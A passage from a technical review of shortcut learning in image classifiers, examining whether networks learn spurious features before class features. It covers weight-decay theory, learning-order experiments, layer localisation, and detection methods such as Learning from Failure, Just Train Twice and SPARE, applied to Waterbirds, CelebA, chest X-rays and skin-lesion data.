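Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a formula for how long such a switch takes. It depends on weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. They assume that a network needs larger parameters to fit the training data with the shortcut than with the class feature. Once the network has fitted the data, the loss no longer pushes the parameters anywhere, and weight decay slowly shrinks them until the shortcut solution is no longer possible. The waiting time is then of order

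T ≈ (1/ηλ) · log(V_shortcut / V_class),

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and each V is the sum of the squared parameters in one type of solution.

If the constant that the formula leaves out is 1, a tenfold difference in V gives a delay of about 23,000 steps at the researchers' usual settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, or 118 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 256. With λ = 0.01, the delay would be ten times as long. The theory predicts that networks with weak weight decay keep the shortcut, those with moderate weight decay switch away from it after a delay, and those with very strong weight decay don't learn.

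Truong and Truong tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with a coloured border, four pixels wide, that matched the class in 95% of the training images. After 200 epochs, the results for their small convolutional network went against the central prediction, because the networks expected to keep the shortcut had at least as high a clean accuracy as those expected to abandon it. Clean accuracy was 58–69% with weak weight decay, 55–58% with moderate and 26–44% with strong. The formula also requires the delay to shrink in proportion to λ, but the measured delay did not.

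They report how the size of the parameters changed during these runs, but not how clean accuracy changed. The parameters of many networks grew and then shrank, which is expected from weight decay whether or not a network changes features. The parameters of two ResNet18 versions, which differed only in how they rescaled the activations between layers, shrank by 66% and 67%, but the networks reached 78.1% and 50.5% clean accuracy.

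Results with a ResNet18 are more favourable. Moderate weight decay gave the highest clean accuracy, 78.1%, compared with 73.9% for weak and 74.7% for strong. But moderate weight decay often works best even without a shortcut, so this doesn't show that the network switched from the shortcut to the class features. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-off group stayed between 7% and 9% at every weight decay setting. On CelebA, it fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%.

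The theory has gaps too. The proof shows that the parameters shrink, but not that the network arrives at a solution based on the class feature. Truong and Truong also contradict themselves. Their main assumption is that the shortcut needs larger parameters, but they argue that networks reach the shortcut first partly because it needs smaller ones. The formula can't yet be used to predict when an image classifier will abandon a shortcut.

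The paper's most convincing result is that clean accuracy fell as the border matched the class in more of the training images, leaving fewer exceptions. With λ = 0.1, clean accuracy was 78.2% when the border matched in half of the images, 74.8% when it matched in 80%, 58.5% when it matched in 95%, and 10.2% when it matched in all of them, which is what guessing would give.

### Does the feature learned first keep an advantage?

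Even if a network learns both features, the order in which it learns them might affect how strongly it represents each one. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks to predict every feature, each with its own output, so no feature could serve as a shortcut for another.

In the simplest experiment, the input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one position, and the hard feature was whether four other positions contained an odd number of ones. A four-layer network learned to report both perfectly, the easy one almost at once. The easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the activations just before the output. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard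 one.

To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap between the easy and hard features but did not close it. A hard feature can be computed in several ways, so they also counted any activity that depended on its four positions, whatever form it took. By this broader measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those trained on both features from the start. Learning order therefore has a lasting effect, but part of the apparent advantage of easy features comes from how one measures them.

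The results for images were less regular. Networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of an object learned colour fastest, but the feature they learned first was not always the one they represented most strongly. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly. On a different task, with three objects in each picture, the ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape.

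A feature that a network represents more strongly can have more influence when someone reuses the network. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their string networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### Learning the objects first

If early learning decided the outcome, a network that learned about objects first should resist a shortcut that becomes available later. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures overlaid with one of ten textures. In the first stage, the texture matched the object's class in between 10% of the pictures, where it carries no information about the class, and 100%. In the second stage, the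 same networks trained on pictures in which the texture predicted the label very reliably. The table gives accuracy on a conflict test, averaged over a small convolutional network and a ResNet18, with three runs of each.

| Texture matches the class in stage one | Before stage two | After 1 epoch of stage two | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
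| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Networks trained with an unreliable texture in the first stage were more accurate before the second stage, but they lost most of this benefit after one epoch of training with the reliable texture. By epoch 48, every network chose the texture's class whenever the texture and object conflicted, so learning the objects first gave almost no protection against the shortcut.

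However, the networks reached at most 30.5% accuracy in the first stage, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a shortcut would override a network that recognised most objects. A simpler experiment used textured digits. When the texture had matched the digit in only 25% of first-stage images, a small attention-based network still had 95.4% accuracy on images where texture and digit conflicted after one epoch of the second stage, while a small convolutional network had 63.3%.

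A score of 0% on a conflict test also does not mean that the network has lost the class features. Park and colleagues trained linear probes on pretrained networks whose parameters they kept fixed, so training could not erase any features. When the texture always matched the label in training, the probes scored 11.4% on the conflict test but 35.6% on test pictures without the texture. The networks' features therefore contained object information, but the texture outweighed it in the conflict test. These probes do not test learning order, because the networks had finished training before they saw any of the textures.

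### Where in the network the damage occurs

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each group of layers contributes to a shortcut. They trained two copies of a network side by side on the same pictures, except that the spurious feature was random for one copy and nearly always matched the label for the other. They then built hybrids in which some layers came from one copy and the rest were trained on the other kind of data.

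One of the spurious features tested was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. The test pictures had random digits. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures with random digits misclassified 4.3% of the test pictures. When the digit matched the label in nearly all of the training pictures, the error rose to 25.3%.

In one hybrid, every layer except the last came from the network trained with the shortcut, and the last layer was trained on pictures with random digits. Only about 24% of the extra error remained, for a total error of about 9%. Across four types of network and three datasets, training the last layer this way removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error. The last layer only weighs the features it receives, so most of the extra error came from failing to use class features that the earlier layers still provided, which is consistent with the success of last-layer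 retraining. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this the last layer's contribution to "forgetting" class features, though those features were still available to it. The remaining 12% to 33% suggests that the earlier layers lost some useful information or never learned it.

In the opposite hybrid, the earlier layers trained on pictures with random digits and only the last layer trained with the shortcut. The ResNet-18 then had almost none of the extra error, because its earlier layers had not learned to pass on the digit in a form the last layer could use. The hybrid also had almost none of the extra error on Waterbirds, but on CelebA the last layer accounted for up to 17.5% of it.

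Park and colleagues' probes did badly in apparently the same situation, with a shortcut available only to the last layer. The earlier layers probably explain the difference. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained theirs on pictures with random digits, so training favored discarding the digits, whereas Park and colleagues used general-purpose networks that had never learned to ignore the textures.

Tsoy and Konstantinov write that networks first encode spurious features and then forget class features. "First" refers to the order of the layers, not to time. They compared networks at the end of training, and their main results are for networks pretrained on ImageNet, so the results do not show whether the early layers encoded the shortcut before the last layer began to underuse the class features.

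## Does the same order appear in real photographs and medical images?

Real photographs and medical images show the same order to some extent. Early in training on pictures of birds and faces, networks misclassify most of the smallest group of images whose background or gender is unusual for their class. This would happen if networks learned the shortcut first, but these images also belong to the rarer class, which networks tend to get wrong early on. On chest X-rays, features that look like shortcuts appear within two epochs, but it is less clear that networks learn them before the signs of disease.

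### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto photographs of oceans, lakes and forests. The birds and backgrounds are real, but the link between them is artificial. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) gives the group sizes as 3,518 landbirds on land, 185 landbirds on water, 1,037 waterbirds on water and 55 waterbirds on land (56 according to Sagawa and colleagues).

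CelebA is a better test of natural shortcuts because its correlation was already in the photographs, not added by researchers. The usual task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training photographs, about 24,000 show blond people, but only 1,387 show blond men.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious feature. A classifier that used only the background in Waterbirds would score 95% on images distributed like the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be 0%.

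When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds early, the network came close to those figures, with 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% on its worst group. When they trained the network until it fitted every training image, worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% with early stopping and 41.1% after full training. These accuracies were measured on new images, so memorisation cannot explain the improvement, and the networks must have relied more on class features later in training. However, they had already trained on ImageNet, so this is again limited evidence about which features they learned first.

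Worst-group accuracy can also be lower because a class is rare. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background carried no information about the bird. The network still recognised only 83–84% of waterbirds, compared with 98% of landbirds, probably because fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds.

### Learning from Failure

Several methods use early training to find images that contradict a shortcut, so a second network can learn more from them. If networks learn shortcuts first, these images should stand out early.

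Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) assume in *Learning from Failure* that a network learns a harmful spurious feature before the class feature. They tested this on Colored MNIST, with colour matching the digit in 99% of training images. The loss on matching images quickly fell to nearly zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first, and began to fall only when the loss on matching images was close to zero. When they made colour the label and the digit the spurious feature, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

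The initial rise is good evidence that the network learned colour first, since learning about digits would have lowered the loss on both kinds of image. The later fall could partly reflect memorisation, because these were training images. But the finished network labelled 45% of new conflicting images correctly, so it had learned something about digits.

The method trains two networks side by side and deliberately exaggerates the first one's early preferences. For an image whose correct label has probability p, it multiplies the usual cross-entropy gradient by p^0.7. An image at p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the first network mostly ignores images it finds hard. The second network weights each image by

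weight = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' losses on that image. An image with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with losses of 0.01 and 0.5 gets 0.02.

This raised accuracy from 50% to 74% on Colored MNIST test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits. When the first network used ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy stayed at 50%. An ordinary network also learns some of the class feature, so its losses don't separate the images well enough. The natural learning order alone is therefore not enough for the method to work.

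On CelebA, Nam and colleagues' method raised accuracy on faces that contradict the usual link between hair colour and gender from 53% to 81%. With heavy makeup as the label, the gain was smaller, from 34% to 45%. They also collected photographs of six activities in their typical places, such as climbing on rock walls and pole vaulting against the sky. The method raised accuracy on the same activities in other places from 52% to 63%.

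These gains show that the method can help with natural shortcuts. They are only indirect evidence about learning order, because the researchers plotted losses only for artificially altered images and did not report how many of the heavily weighted photographs contradicted the shortcut.

### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) checked which images their method found. They assume that a network with limited training fits the images on which a shortcut works but not the others. They train a network for a set number of epochs, collect the training images it misclassifies, and then train a final network on data in which each of those images appears many times per epoch (100 times for Waterbirds).

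The table gives the estimated number of images in each Waterbirds group that the first network misclassified, calculated from the group sizes and the rates that Liu and colleagues report.

| Group | Misclassified images | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 49 | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 69 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on water | 133 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 4 | 0.1% |

The method found nearly all the waterbirds on land but missed most of the landbirds on water. More than half of the images it collected were waterbirds on water. A network that used only the background would have labelled all of these correctly and all the landbirds on water incorrectly. This network seems to have relied partly on the background and partly on the fact that most training images show landbirds.

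The result for CelebA was similar. After one epoch, the network misclassified 95% of blond men, but they made up only 9% of its errors. It also misclassified just under half of all blond women, who made up about three-quarters of the errors even though they fit the usual link between gender and hair colour. Gender clearly affected the network's answers, but so did the rarity of blond hair.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. These gains aren't proof that it found the images that contradict the shortcut, because when Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to repeat exactly those images, worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% and 57.2%. The other images in the error set apparently help by making the rare class more common. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered accuracy by 6 points, while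 replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points.

Liu and colleagues trained the first network on CelebA for one epoch, or about 1,270 updates with batches of 128 images. On Waterbirds, they trained it for 60 epochs, or about 4,500 updates with batches of 64, using a very small learning rate and a strong penalty on large parameters. A stopping point that works on one dataset may therefore be much too early or too late on another.

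### SPARE and a theorem about the early phase

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARE, a method that groups images by the network's outputs instead of its errors. After the first epoch or two, SPARE divides the images in each class into clusters with similar outputs, then samples images from small clusters more often during the rest of training. The idea is that a spurious feature pushes the outputs for matching images towards the right class and those for conflicting images away from it.

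To justify this, they model each image as

x = v_c + v_s + ξ,

where v_c is the class feature, v_s is the spurious feature and ξ is random noise. The two features are at right angles. A wide two-layer network learns to output +1 for one class and −1 for the other, using squared error. At first it is almost linear, and the features' contributions to the output for the right class grow at rates proportional to

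- class feature: ‖v_c‖² · n_c/n
- spurious feature: ‖v_s‖² · (n_same − n_other)/n

Here n is the number of images, and n_c is the number in the class. Of the images with this spurious feature, n_same are in the class and n_other are in the other class.

Suppose each class has 1,000 images, 950 with the usual background and 50 with the other one. The fractions are then 0.5 for the class feature and 0.45 for the background. If both features have strength 1, the network learns the class feature slightly faster. If the background has strength 2 instead, its rate is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, compared with 0.5 for the class feature, so the network learns the background much faster.

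The clusters can separate in both cases. With the strong background, the output for the right class changes at a rate of 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 on matching images and 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 on conflicting ones. With equal strengths, the rates are 0.95 and 0.05, which still differ clearly if the noise is small. SPARE could find the right groups even if the network learned the class feature first, so its success does not show that networks learn shortcuts first.

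A second theorem covers the end of this nearly linear phase, after roughly (d log d)/η steps, where d is the number of input dimensions and η the learning rate. Let R be a feature's noise divided by its strength, with R_s for the spurious feature and R_c for the class feature. In the majority group, the class feature's contribution to the output is then at most

√2 · R_s/R_c + a small error.

When the correct output has size 1, an R_s of 0.1 and an R_c of 1 give a limit of about 0.14, so the network has barely used the class feature and relies mostly on the spurious one. If R_s is 0.5, the limit is 0.71, which rules out very little. As in the two-weight example, squared error discourages large weights on noisy features.

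The theorem requires classes of equal size and minority groups whose share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. It also assumes that the linear approximation still holds when the network receives one feature alone, which Yang and colleagues checked on Colored MNIST. They argue that the network then keeps ignoring the class feature because its loss on the majority group is already close to zero, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained networks recognised birds well on grey backgrounds even after training on birds with matching backgrounds, so a pretrained network need not ignore the class feature.

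Yang and colleagues also showed a network parts of Waterbirds pictures early in training. Its output changed little when they left only the background, but a lot when they left only the bird. This is evidence that the network used the background first, and it is more direct than the evidence from the clusters. However, a bird without a background is also an unfamiliar kind of picture, which may explain part of the change.

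In their comparison, SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, while Just Train Twice reached 83.1% and 81.5%. When the researchers combined SPARE's groups with Just Train Twice's way of repeating images, accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%. Better groups thus account for about 3 of the 8.5 points between the two methods on Waterbirds, and the rest came from how SPARE used its groups.

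SPARE's groups in CelebA also followed gender more closely than hair colour, while Just Train Twice's groups followed hair colour more closely. Part of this difference comes from SPARE's design, which divides each class separately and so prevents the rare class from filling the minority group.

### Chest X-rays

Murali and colleagues looked for shortcuts in X-rays using prediction depth, the layer at which a network's answer settles. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to detect Covid-19, pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

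The healthy and diseased images in the Covid-19 and pneumonia datasets came largely from different collections, so any difference in how the collections were made could reveal the label. For both datasets, the plot of prediction depths had a very high peak between layers 1 and 4, which is suspicious because even people find these diseases hard to recognise. At layer 4, Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside the lungs.

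The pneumothorax images all came from one collection, but many patients had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88 after the first epoch. The first two stayed about the same height during training, while the third grew as the network's predictions for harder images settled. Grad-CAM highlighted drains and irrelevant marks in the early layers. In all the datasets with spurious features, the early peak was visible by the second epoch.

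To check the role of the drains, the researchers compared diseased patients with and without them, using the same healthy patients both times. The AUC was 0.94 with drains and 0.74 without. The two diseased groups may also differ in how visible their disease is, so digitally adding drains to healthy X-rays would be a cleaner test. But the average prediction depth was also lower when every diseased patient in the dataset had a drain (53) than when none did (75), which supports the view that drains made the task easier.

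The evidence about order is weaker. The late peak at layer 88 was also present after the first epoch, so the network was already using its later layers to reach its answers for some images. It may have been learning signs of disease while it learned to detect drains. A conflict test after every few hundred steps could show whether it learned one before the other.

### How reliable is early detection?

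Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure don't require information about which training images contradict the shortcut, but they do require it for a smaller validation set. The researchers use it to choose the stopping epoch and other settings. Liu and colleagues also tried using average accuracy to make these choices instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method and dataset | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
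|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |

A few labelled images can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% accuracy on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. The greater difficulty is that someone has to know what the shortcut is before labelling the groups. SPARE depends less on group labels because it searches only the first few epochs, but on the standard benchmarks the researchers still used the labels to choose when to form the clusters.

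Wrong labels are a problem for methods that look for early errors. If 1% of the labels in Waterbirds were wrong, about 48 images would be mislabelled, nearly as many as show waterbirds on land. Networks tend to give mislabelled images their true label early in training, so Just Train Twice would count most of them as errors and repeat each one 100 times.

The same method can also perform very differently on similar data. Nam and colleagues report 63% accuracy for Learning from Failure on Colored MNIST with a 99.5% match between colour and digit. At the same level of correlation, Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 25% and a worst-group accuracy of 0% for the method, though they used a different network and grouped the digits into five classes.

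Detection is even harder when a dataset contains several shortcuts. UrbanCars contains pictures of city and country cars, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. When neither matched, accuracy fell by 40 to 52 points with Just Train Twice, depending on the stopping epoch, and by 9 points with SPARE.

Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes, without specifying which shortcut to look for. They found from the clusters that the network associated green leaves with insects and often mistook frogs for insects. This is their most realistic test, since the correlation was natural and they had not known about it.

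They then labelled the backgrounds of insects and frogs by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 82.6% for Just Train Twice. The comparison favours SPARE somewhat, because it measures how well each method finds a shortcut that SPARE had already revealed. Accuracy on minority frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%, but all the reported accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/26. If the test set had only 26 such frogs, the gain was three more images classified correctly.

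Early detection can also miss shortcuts that a network learns late. At a large learning rate, Li and colleagues' network began to use the patch only after epoch 30, so a search in the first two epochs would probably have missed it. Such a search could also miss a natural shortcut that depends on equally fine distinctions.

Some datasets contain no images that contradict the shortcut. Le and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions from ISIC, a medical image archive. Coloured patches appear in 47% of the benign images and in none of the 1,571 malignant ones. When the researchers added patches to malignant test images, a ResNet-18's accuracy on them fell from 57% to 37%. Two vision transformers recognised 12% and 16% of the malignant images with patches. A method that uses early errors could identify malignant images as hard, and one that uses clusters might separate the benign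 images with patches from those without. But neither method could give more weight to malignant images with patches, because the training set has none.
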